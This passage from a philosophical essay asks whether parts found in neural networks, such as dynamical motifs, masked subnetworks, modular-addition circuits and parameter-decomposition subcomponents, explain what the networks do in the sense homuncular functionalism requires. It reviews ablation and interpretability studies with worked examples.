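Driscoll and colleagues also worked out what some of the parts do. Several of their 15 tasks required the network to remember a direction. During the delay, activity settled on a ring of nearly stable states, and its position on the ring stored the direction. Different tasks used the same ring. Two tasks that required remembering only a category shared a simpler arrangement, with one stable state for each category. The researchers call such reusable patterns *dynamical motifs*. In one softplus network, silencing a cluster that helped turn a memory into a response impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response.

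One might suspect that a small network reuses motifs because it lacks room for separate ones. But when Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times as large on two related tasks, these still shared motifs. Something similar may happen in brains. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same subspaces of neural activity carried the relevant information in more than one task. (A subspace is a set of directions in the activity, like the direction for a in the first example.)

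Motifs are good candidates for the parts that homuncular functionalism requires. Remembering a direction is a simpler job than any of the tasks that use it, and we can explain how the network remembers by describing the ring, without assuming that anything inside remembers. Motifs are also larger than a single unit and smaller than the whole network, which is the range where Lycan needed to find parts.

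### Learning to add twice

Networks don't always reuse a part when they could. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for parts among the weights, because two jobs can use the same unit but depend on different connections. (Researchers have since developed *parameter decomposition*, which splits the weights into components.) Csordás and colleagues froze a trained network's weights and trained a *mask*, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The training rewarded correct answers on one job and penalised every weight the mask kept, so it left a smaller network that could still do that job.

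In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to give the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. It could have learned to use the same weights for both sums. To check whether it had, Csordás and colleagues identified the weights it needed for one sum, removed them and tested the network on both sums.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
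|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | None | 100% | 100% |
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| Recurrent | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is a *double dissociation*, in which removing one part harms task A but not B, and removing another harms B but not A. Neurologists regard it as the best evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Here, though, both parts do the same job, so a double dissociation shows only that two tasks depend on separate parts, which may be copies of each other.

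Csordás and colleagues found that weight sharing between two tasks depended more on whether the tasks used the same input and output units than on how similar they were. This may partly explain why the networks Driscoll and colleagues studied reused their motifs, since all the tasks in that study used the same output units.

The masks also revealed a failure of systematicity, the ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks would lack. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They then trained a mask on examples that used "jump" only by itself, and many combinations of other commands. If one part of the network applied "twice" to any action, the mask would have kept that part for the other actions, and "jump twice" would still have worked. Instead, the masked networks did badly on combinations with "jump". In the recurrent network,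 the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for JUMP. The network had apparently learned particular combinations instead of a general rule. This result may not apply to newer networks, because these were small networks from 2020, and the one that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 combined words much better.

### Three ways to separate two jobs

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned the point about rotation into a test. They take the list of activities in one layer, h, and look for a table of numbers, Q, that converts it into a new list, z = Qh. The new list has three blocks, one for job A, one for job B and one for everything else. They allow Q to do progressively more:

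1. In *unit-level* separation, Q only puts the units in a different order, so each block is a set of whole units.
2. In *orthogonal* separation, Q can also rotate the activity.
3. In *linear* separation, Q can also stretch and skew it, within limits, as long as the change is reversible.

Each kind of separation includes the one before it. Rotation may not be enough, however. Suppose one unit carries a + b and another carries b. Increasing a moves the activity along the first unit's axis, and increasing b moves it diagonally. These directions are 45° apart, and a rotation keeps its axes at right angles, so it can't line up with both. But a linear map can subtract the second unit from the first to get a, and take b directly from the second unit. If a is 3 and b is 1, the units are at 4 and 1. Removing a leaves them at 1 and 1, and removing b leaves them at 3 and 0.

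For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q so that a simple readout can get the right answers for task A from the first block and for task B from the second. This training doesn't directly penalise a block for containing something the other task needs, but they save the version of Q that scores best on a rough measure of separation. They then test the result by *ablation*, which means removing part of a system to see what it can no longer do. They run the network on new trials, and at every time step they apply Q, set one block to zero, reverse Q and let the network continue.

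They score each test with a *double-dissociation index*:

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

S₁ is the drop in accuracy on task 1 when the block for task 1 is removed, and S₂ is the same for task 2. C₁ and C₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each removal should have spared. The index compares the weaker of the two intended effects with the worse of the two side effects. It can't go below 0, and a score of 1 would mean that each removal destroyed performance on its own task and left the other unaffected.

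One set of ten tanh networks received noisy information about motion and colour, and a cue told them which one to report. The average accuracies with linear separation were:

| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger side effect from the smaller intended drop gives an index of about 0.28. This is better than it looks, because guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so the index would have been only 0.37 if each removal had reduced one task to guessing and left the other alone. Reordering the units and rotating the activity both gave indexes close to zero in these networks. Removing the block for everything else harmed both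 tasks, so the network doesn't consist of two independent halves.

Saha and colleagues then returned to the kind of network Yang and colleagues had studied. They trained networks on 11 tasks and tried to separate two that have little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Kind of separation | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
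| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network has parts that silencing units didn't reveal, as Driscoll and colleagues had suggested. The score of 0.00 comes from assigning each unit to the task in which its activity varied more. A search for a better assignment raised the score only to 0.08. Saha and colleagues couldn't try every way of dividing 256 units, so a better one might exist. Their searches don't always find the best answer, because in the softplus network the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation, although a linear map can do anything a rotation can.

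### Does the map create the separation it finds?

A linear map that can stretch and skew a network's activity might create a separation that wasn't there. Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways. In the motion and colour networks, trained maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the activity just as much scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. They also tried the method on two overlapping tasks, choosing the stronger of two stimuli and doing so after a delay. The second task requires everything the first does, so the method should not separate them, and no linear map did so with an index above about 0.05.

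These controls show that the method doesn't find a double dissociation in every network or for every pair of tasks. But linear separation is still a weak requirement. If a network carries two quantities along different directions, however close together, some linear map can separate them, as in the example with a + b and b. The limit on stretching helps, but in some image experiments the maps stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others. I would therefore give more weight to the tanh network's score of 0.37 with rotation than to its score of 0.47 with a general linear map.

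The results for vision and language models are weaker evidence because they don't come from ablation. Saha and colleagues redrew 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles and trained Q on the resulting 640,000 images. Pictures of the same scene should end up close together in one block, whatever their style, and pictures in the same style should end up close together in the other, whatever they show. They then checked which new images were neighbours in each block.

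| Kind of separation in Swin-Base, a vision model | Advantage of the style block at matching style | Advantage of the content block at matching content |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| Rotation | 7.2 times | 2.6 times |
| General linear map | 16.1 times | 5.3 times |

Most of the other vision models gave similar results, but style was hard to separate in the widely used ResNet family. With shuffled labels, the advantages for images almost disappeared. Grammar and meaning separated in three small language models. In Pythia 410M, for example, the block for meaning found the sentence with matching grammar only about 6% as often as the block for grammar did.

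The abstract describes these as dissociations "under subspace ablation", but Saha and colleagues didn't remove the content block and check whether the model could still recognise objects. They propose that test as a next step. In their motion and colour networks, the single direction that best predicted the motion accounted for about 77% of the variation, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Similarly, a block that can be used to find pictures in the same style may contain information about style that the model doesn't use.

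Even the ablation results only separate one whole task from another, much as Brooks separated his layers for avoiding and exploring. Homuncular functionalists also need each task divided into simpler steps, which Driscoll and colleagues began to do when they found the ring that stores a direction.

### Putting the parts back together

If we have really divided a network into parts, we should be able to reassemble them and get the same behaviour. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, require this of networks that sort inputs into classes. They test it near the *decision boundary*, where a tiny change in the input would alter the network's answer, because two networks can give the same answers on all the easy cases and still give different answers on the difficult ones.

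They train a mask for each class, which keeps only the units needed to recognise that class. To classify something, they run all the parts and choose the class whose part gives the highest score. In their experiments, the division counts as successful if

1. the reassembled parts disagree with the original network on at most 10% of borderline inputs;
2. no two parts overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of units they share divided by the number that at least one of them uses; and
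3. each part leaves out at least 30% of the units.

An input counts as borderline here if the gap between its two highest scores is among the smallest fifth. BERT-small, a small language model, met all three conditions when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 kinds, but not when it sorted news stories into four.

| Task and method for BERT-small | Disagreement on borderline inputs | Largest overlap | Successful? |
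|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries, trained masks | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| News stories, trained masks | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| Encyclopedia entries, an existing pruning method | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |

Reproducing the original answers does not show that the parts have separate jobs unless the parts also differ. The pruning method reproduced the answers almost perfectly, but only by giving every class nearly the same part. Every way Lee and colleagues tried to divide two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, either changed the answers or produced nearly identical parts.

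The successful result is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems. Each part kept half the units. Two random halves would share about a quarter of all the units and together use about three quarters, giving an overlap of 0.33. The largest overlap Lee and colleagues found was 0.36, so their second condition doesn't show that the parts are more specialised than random halves. Lee and colleagues also didn't remove one class's part and check whether the network could still recognise the other classes. The network may have more units than it needs, in which case many different halves could do the same job.

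Lee and colleagues conclude that whether a network can be divided depends on its architecture, because language models store information about each class in separate places and vision models don't. Their results make this doubtful, since the same language model succeeded on one task and failed on another. They accept that the model, the task and the amount of pruning all matter.

An earlier study by Csordás and colleagues suggests the opposite for vision. They found weights in image classifiers that served mainly one class. When they removed the weights needed only for aeroplanes, the network did much worse on aeroplanes, often misclassifying them as birds or ships, but hardly any worse on other classes. They removed single weights, whereas Lee and colleagues removed whole units, so a network may have separate parts at one level of detail and not at another.

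### Networks that engineers build from experts

Engineers can also divide a network before they train it. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Training determines what each expert does, so despite the name, an expert need not specialize in a subject such as law or biology.

Mistral AI released Mixtral, a model with eight experts in each layer, and reported in 2024 that the router used them in much the same proportions for biology abstracts as for philosophy papers. The router's choices were more clearly related to the form of the text. For instance, it often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert. Later that year, the OLMoE team, whose model has 64 smaller experts in each layer, found that some of its experts were much more active on scientific papers or computer code than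 on other text.

So experts can develop specialities that we recognise, but dividing a network into experts doesn't guarantee that they will. The router's choices also show when an expert is active, but not what it does. An expert that is active whenever the model reads computer code might just be handling the indentation, and another expert might be able to do the same work. To find out, researchers would have to disable the expert and see what the model could no longer do.

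## When does a part found in a network explain what the network does?

Disabling a part can show that a network needs it without showing what the part does. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find out both. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. The field rests on the premise that the components of a trained network have specific roles. For one small network, researchers have worked out these roles in enough detail to meet Dennett's standard.

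### Adding on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is *modular addition*, which we do on a clock when we work out that four hours after 11 is 3. The network was a small *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. In a transformer, a step called *attention* lets the processing of one token draw on other tokens.

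They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of those right and nearly all the others wrong, so it had memorised the answers. Thousands of rounds of training later, it began to get the other pairs right too. By then the network

1. turned each number into an angle, stored as a cosine and a sine;
2. combined these into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together;
3. gave every possible answer a score, which was highest for the answer whose angle matched the total; and
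4. did this at several frequencies, meaning different speeds of going round the circle, and added up the scores.

3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, each about 51.4° (360° / 7) further round than the one before.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |

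The second step uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (0.43 × −0.22) + (−0.90 × −0.97) ≈ 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle for 1. Each answer's score is the cosine of the difference between its angle and 51.4°, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
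|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, going round once | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score, going round twice | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Adding the second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters more with 113 numbers, because at the slowest frequency the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998.

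Nanda and colleagues' main network relied on five frequencies. Removing any one of them made its predictions much worse, while removing every frequency except these five improved them slightly. The network's last step mostly used ten directions in the activity of the hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers removed those directions, the network did worse than guessing.

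This analysis meets Figdor's three requirements, although most people would find adding on a clock easier than trigonometry. A part is simpler in the relevant sense if it has to understand less, and multiplying stored numbers takes no understanding of angles or remainders. The analysis also has levels, as Lycan would expect. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as combining rotations by means of sines and cosines.

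### Another way to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks can learn a different procedure. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is at 205.7°. Doubling that angle gives 411.4°, the same direction as 51.4°, so the answer is again 1.

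The Pizza is less reliable when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where a small error changes its direction a lot. For example, 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 should both give 1, but the midpoint of 4 and 4 is on the circle, while the midpoint of 2 and 6 is only 22% of the way out from the centre. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident about 2 + 6 than about 4 + 4, whereas a Clock network should be equally confident about both sums.

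Zhong and colleagues found this difference between two networks trained on modular addition. In the network whose attention they held fixed, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores at a single frequency, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. So two analyses can both divide modular addition into simple steps, even though only one may be true of a particular network.

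Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this example. They took the trained networks from the 2023 study, grouped the hidden units by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In both networks, the input to each group formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza predicts. They conclude that the Clock doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that such networks share one general plan, in which each frequency partly narrows down the answer. In the table of scores, for example, going round once favours 0, 1 and 2, and going round twice favours 1, 4 and 5, so 1 is the only number that both favour.

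The two sides may be describing different stages. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the inputs to the hidden units, while Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of the sum in their outputs. A Pizza network also produces these, but makes them smaller when the midpoint is near the centre. Whether the networks use "the same algorithm" then depends partly on whether we count that difference in size.

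Researchers can also miss an algorithm by looking for it in the wrong form. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they seemed to because researchers had analyzed them with a mathematical transform suited to addition. With one suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so 3 × 5 is 3⁶. Both 15 and 3⁶ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

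### Splitting a language model's weights

Nobody has a formula for what a language model should do, so researchers can't check its parts against one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead set out general requirements for a good division into parts and trained a program to meet them. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

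They left out the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers at the start and turn lists into scores at the end. They divided the weights of the four layers in between into *subcomponents*, each of which reads one pattern and writes another. Suppose a subcomponent reads with the list (1, −1) and writes with the list (2, 0, 1). If the input is (5, 3), it calculates 5 − 3 = 2 and adds twice its second list, (4, 0, 2), to the output. If the input is (4, 4), it calculates 0 and adds nothing, so removing it makes no difference on that occasion. The requirements are that

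1. the subcomponents add up to the original weights;
2. the model needs as few of them as possible for any one input;
3. the output stays the same whichever of the unneeded ones we remove; and
4. each does something as simple as possible.

The third requirement, which Bushnaq and colleagues call *mechanistic faithfulness*, is that removing any combination of unneeded subcomponents, fully or partially, should leave the network's output nearly unchanged. Suppose that one subcomponent adds 5 to the score of some word and another subtracts 5. Both count as needed because removing only one changes the score by 5, even though removing both changes nothing. The researchers can't try every combination, so they use *adversarial ablation*, in which a program searches for the full or partial removals of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that would change the output most. They train the subcomponents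 so that these removals have little effect.

Without this test, someone could cheat on the second requirement by inventing a separate subcomponent for each training text that produces only the model's output for that text. Each text would need only one subcomponent, but we would learn no more about the model than we learn about understanding requests from Winograd's stored sentence. The test rules this out because the subcomponents made for other texts would interfere whenever some of them were left in.

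Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. They then measured how well different selections of these subcomponents predicted text.

| What they ran | Average error | Share of the original training that gives the same error |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones and random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
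| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The needed subcomponents alone predict text about as well as the original model did 12% of the way through its training, so the "unneeded" ones together clearly contribute something. The division also fails under an adversarial search for the worst combination. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions, the damaged model was at 0.8 after 20 search steps and at 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want to make the division more robust, but not perfectly so, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter.

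### The princess lost her crown

Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of how much a small circuit can leave out. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. When they looked for the subcomponents that matter to this prediction, they found 150 with adversarial ablation but only six without it. The six form two groups. One group carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

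The six subcomponents alone give "her" a probability of 90%, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". This doesn't show that the rest are irrelevant, because when the adversary could bring back any of the others, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. With the 150, it fell only to 44%. Bushnaq and colleagues think that the six fail to suppress parts of the model that would predict other words.

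Piccinini and Craver worried that a flow chart might show only how a system *could* do something, and the six-part circuit has this fault. It predicts "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which suggests that it is not a scaled-down copy of the model's process.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely on colons elsewhere. They changed its output so that the model would predict "o" next and turn every emoticon into a surprised face. This worked, but a conventional method trained on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects, and they admit they picked a favourable case. The edit confirms that the subcomponent distinguishes emoticons from other uses of a colon. It is weaker evidence of what the subcomponent did before the edit, since they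 replaced its output.

Their circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular text, but nobody can calculate the model's answer from a diagram alone. For modular addition, we can calculate the answer from the analysis, as we did for 3 + 5. For "her", we know roughly where the information goes but not exactly what the model does with it on the way, so the work is unfinished by the homuncular standard.

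### Circuits in larger models

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model far larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues divided. They worked from the model's activity instead of its weights. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a substitute for some of the model's layers that imitates them using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model answered a question.

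When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the total. Another set computed the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1.

Someone might have got this functional analysis wrong by reasoning about the task. Cummins's school method for multiplication passes digits and carries from one step to the next, whereas Haiku used two partial calculations side by side. The example also shows that the model's own account of its steps is poor evidence of what they are.

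A substitute might reach the right answer differently from the original. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore checked many of their findings by changing the original model's activity. For example, Haiku normally names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but replacing the features for Texas with those for California made it answer Sacramento. Anthropic's 2026 experiments that swapped "spider" for "ant" are a similar test. But Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

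Bushnaq and colleagues object that transcoders can perform calculations the original network couldn't. Their own method splits the network's weights into subcomponents, which avoids this problem because any selection of subcomponents is still a set of weights for the same network. It also handles attention more naturally. Engineers divide attention into *heads*, which run side by side, but in the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the subcomponents that made it attend to recent tokens were spread across several heads. That model was smaller than Haiku, and nobody knows yet how well the method would work on a model of Haiku's size.

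### Is there only one way to divide a network?

Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that *sparse autoencoders*, a widely used way to find features, don't reveal a network's basic units. These programs learn a dictionary of directions, a few of which can be added together to reproduce the network's activity. The features depend on the dictionary's size, and larger dictionaries contained some that smaller ones had missed. Many features could also be divided again, such as one for Einstein that split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

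Some of this is no problem for homuncular functionalism, which expects parts to have parts. A heart has valves and is still a real part of the body. But dividing "Einstein" only shows which ideas the feature combines, much as Smolensky's cup of coffee combined a burnt smell with a hot liquid. It doesn't split a job among simpler parts, or show what job the feature does.

The more serious worry is that two ways of dividing a network into parts might cut across each other. Also in 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical tasks such as *exclusive or*, where the output is on if exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check a great many possible explanations. They found that several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit often had several interpretations.

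A made-up network with two hidden units shows how a circuit can have two interpretations.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output: 4 × (unit 1 − unit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we count unit 1 as on whenever it is above zero, and unit 2 as on only when it reaches 1. Unit 1 then detects "at least one input", unit 2 detects "both inputs", and the output is on when unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. If we swap the two thresholds, unit 2 detects "at least one", unit 1 detects "both", and the output is on when unit 2 is on and unit 1 is off. Under both interpretations, the output is correct for every input.

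We can decide between the two interpretations by setting unit 1 to 1 and unit 2 to 0. The first predicts that the output will be on, and the second predicts that it will be off. The output is 4, so the second is wrong. The units never take these values together in normal use, so we couldn't decide between the interpretations just by watching the network.

Interventions don't always single out one explanation, however. Méloux and colleagues found cases in which several algorithms passed the standard intervention tests, and cases in which one algorithm matched different parts of the same network. They suggest that researchers could either adopt stricter tests or accept more than one explanation, as long as each lets us predict and control the network well.

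Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division, so they prefer the second option, and on their view feature splitting need not be a problem. Bushnaq and colleagues make some progress towards the first. When they allowed up to four times as many subcomponents as in their main experiment, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders kept using nearly all the features available to them. This suggests that the number of parts doesn't depend only on how many the researchers allow. But the result still depends on how much weight they give to each requirement, and they say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

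A homuncular functionalist can accept Williams and colleagues' view if the different ways of dividing a network fit together, as organs and cells do. If two divisions assign incompatible jobs to the same activity and every experiment supports both equally, there is no fact about which job the activity does. Méloux and colleagues found something close to this in very small networks, but that doesn't show that it is normal in large ones.

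### The Donkey Kong transistor

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard methods from neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, as it started three video games. Then they removed one transistor at a time. Some removals stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but not *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

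The chip's transistors make up circuits that add numbers, store them, or decode instructions. Different games happen to rely on different details of those circuits, so a neuroscientist would be careless to call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor." A correct account would name the circuits and explain how each works, but removing single transistors didn't provide that account.

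*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mistake as confusing a part's *causal relevance* (changing the part changes the behaviour) with its *causal role* (what the part does). Its example is a brain region involved in zebra finches' song. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts singing at once because it upsets other regions that the song depends on, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the region.

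Bushnaq and colleagues think one subcomponent in the last layer of their model mainly keeps the activity at its usual size, which many later calculations depend on. Removing it ruins the model's prediction of a closing bracket after "< u , v", so someone could easily mistake it for the part that closes brackets.

Comparing different tasks helps prevent such mistakes. One subcomponent appears in both the princess circuit and the bracket circuit, and the model needs it for nearly every token. It helps the model attend to the previous token, whatever that token is. This makes it much more like the chip's adder than a Donkey Kong transistor. A researcher who had studied only the princess circuit might have missed this general role.

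Removing parts can also lead to the opposite mistake, where a part with a real job may seem to do nothing. When researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the network sometimes make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists dealt with a similar problem in mice. Activity on both sides of a mouse's brain indicates which movement it is preparing. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the other quickly restored its pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern didn't return in time. Adversarial ablation has a similar advantage over removing one part at a time, because it also tests combinations.

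This does not show that the new methods would pass Jonas and Kording's test. Earlier versions of parameter decomposition did pass a small version of it by recovering known mechanisms from small artificial networks. A harder version could use a compiler that researchers at DeepMind built in 2023, which turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. If someone compiled a program with a few hundred steps, we could check whether a method found the right steps or only parts with plausible names.

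### What a label leaves out

Researchers often have a language model label each part they find by showing it texts on which that part is active. They can check how well those texts belong together by adding a text that doesn't belong and asking a language model to pick it out. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their subcomponents did about as well on this check as ordinary transcoder features, once they ignored cases in which a subcomponent mattered very little.

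A high score means that the part responds to a recognisable kind of text, which is useful to know but doesn't yet identify a subcapacity. Williams and colleagues make a related distinction between the *content* of a representation, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and its *vehicle*, the activity that carries this content. We can infer a likely content from the label "active on emoticons", but not whether the part recognises emoticons, chooses the next character or keeps the model from treating a colon as punctuation.

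Labels can also misdescribe what a part does. A subcomponent in the princess circuit responds to female names, but also to scientific writing. The automatic labels for two others omitted that they are mostly active near the beginning of a text. Another pair of subcomponents connects the word "is" to an earlier "it", including an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence, so "finds the subject of the verb" would be a plausible but inaccurate label.

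Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part is supposed to perform and working out what else should happen if that is correct. The matching experiment on "The prince lost" is a good example. It also produced a circuit of six subcomponents, but the ones that carried information from "prince" were active in both male and female contexts, so "detects maleness" seemed a poor label. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that the model predicts "his" by default unless something indicates a female. If so, these six alone should predict "his" even after "The princess lost", because they don't include the part that carries the information that she is female. Bushnaq and colleagues ran that sentence using only those six, and the model predicted "his".
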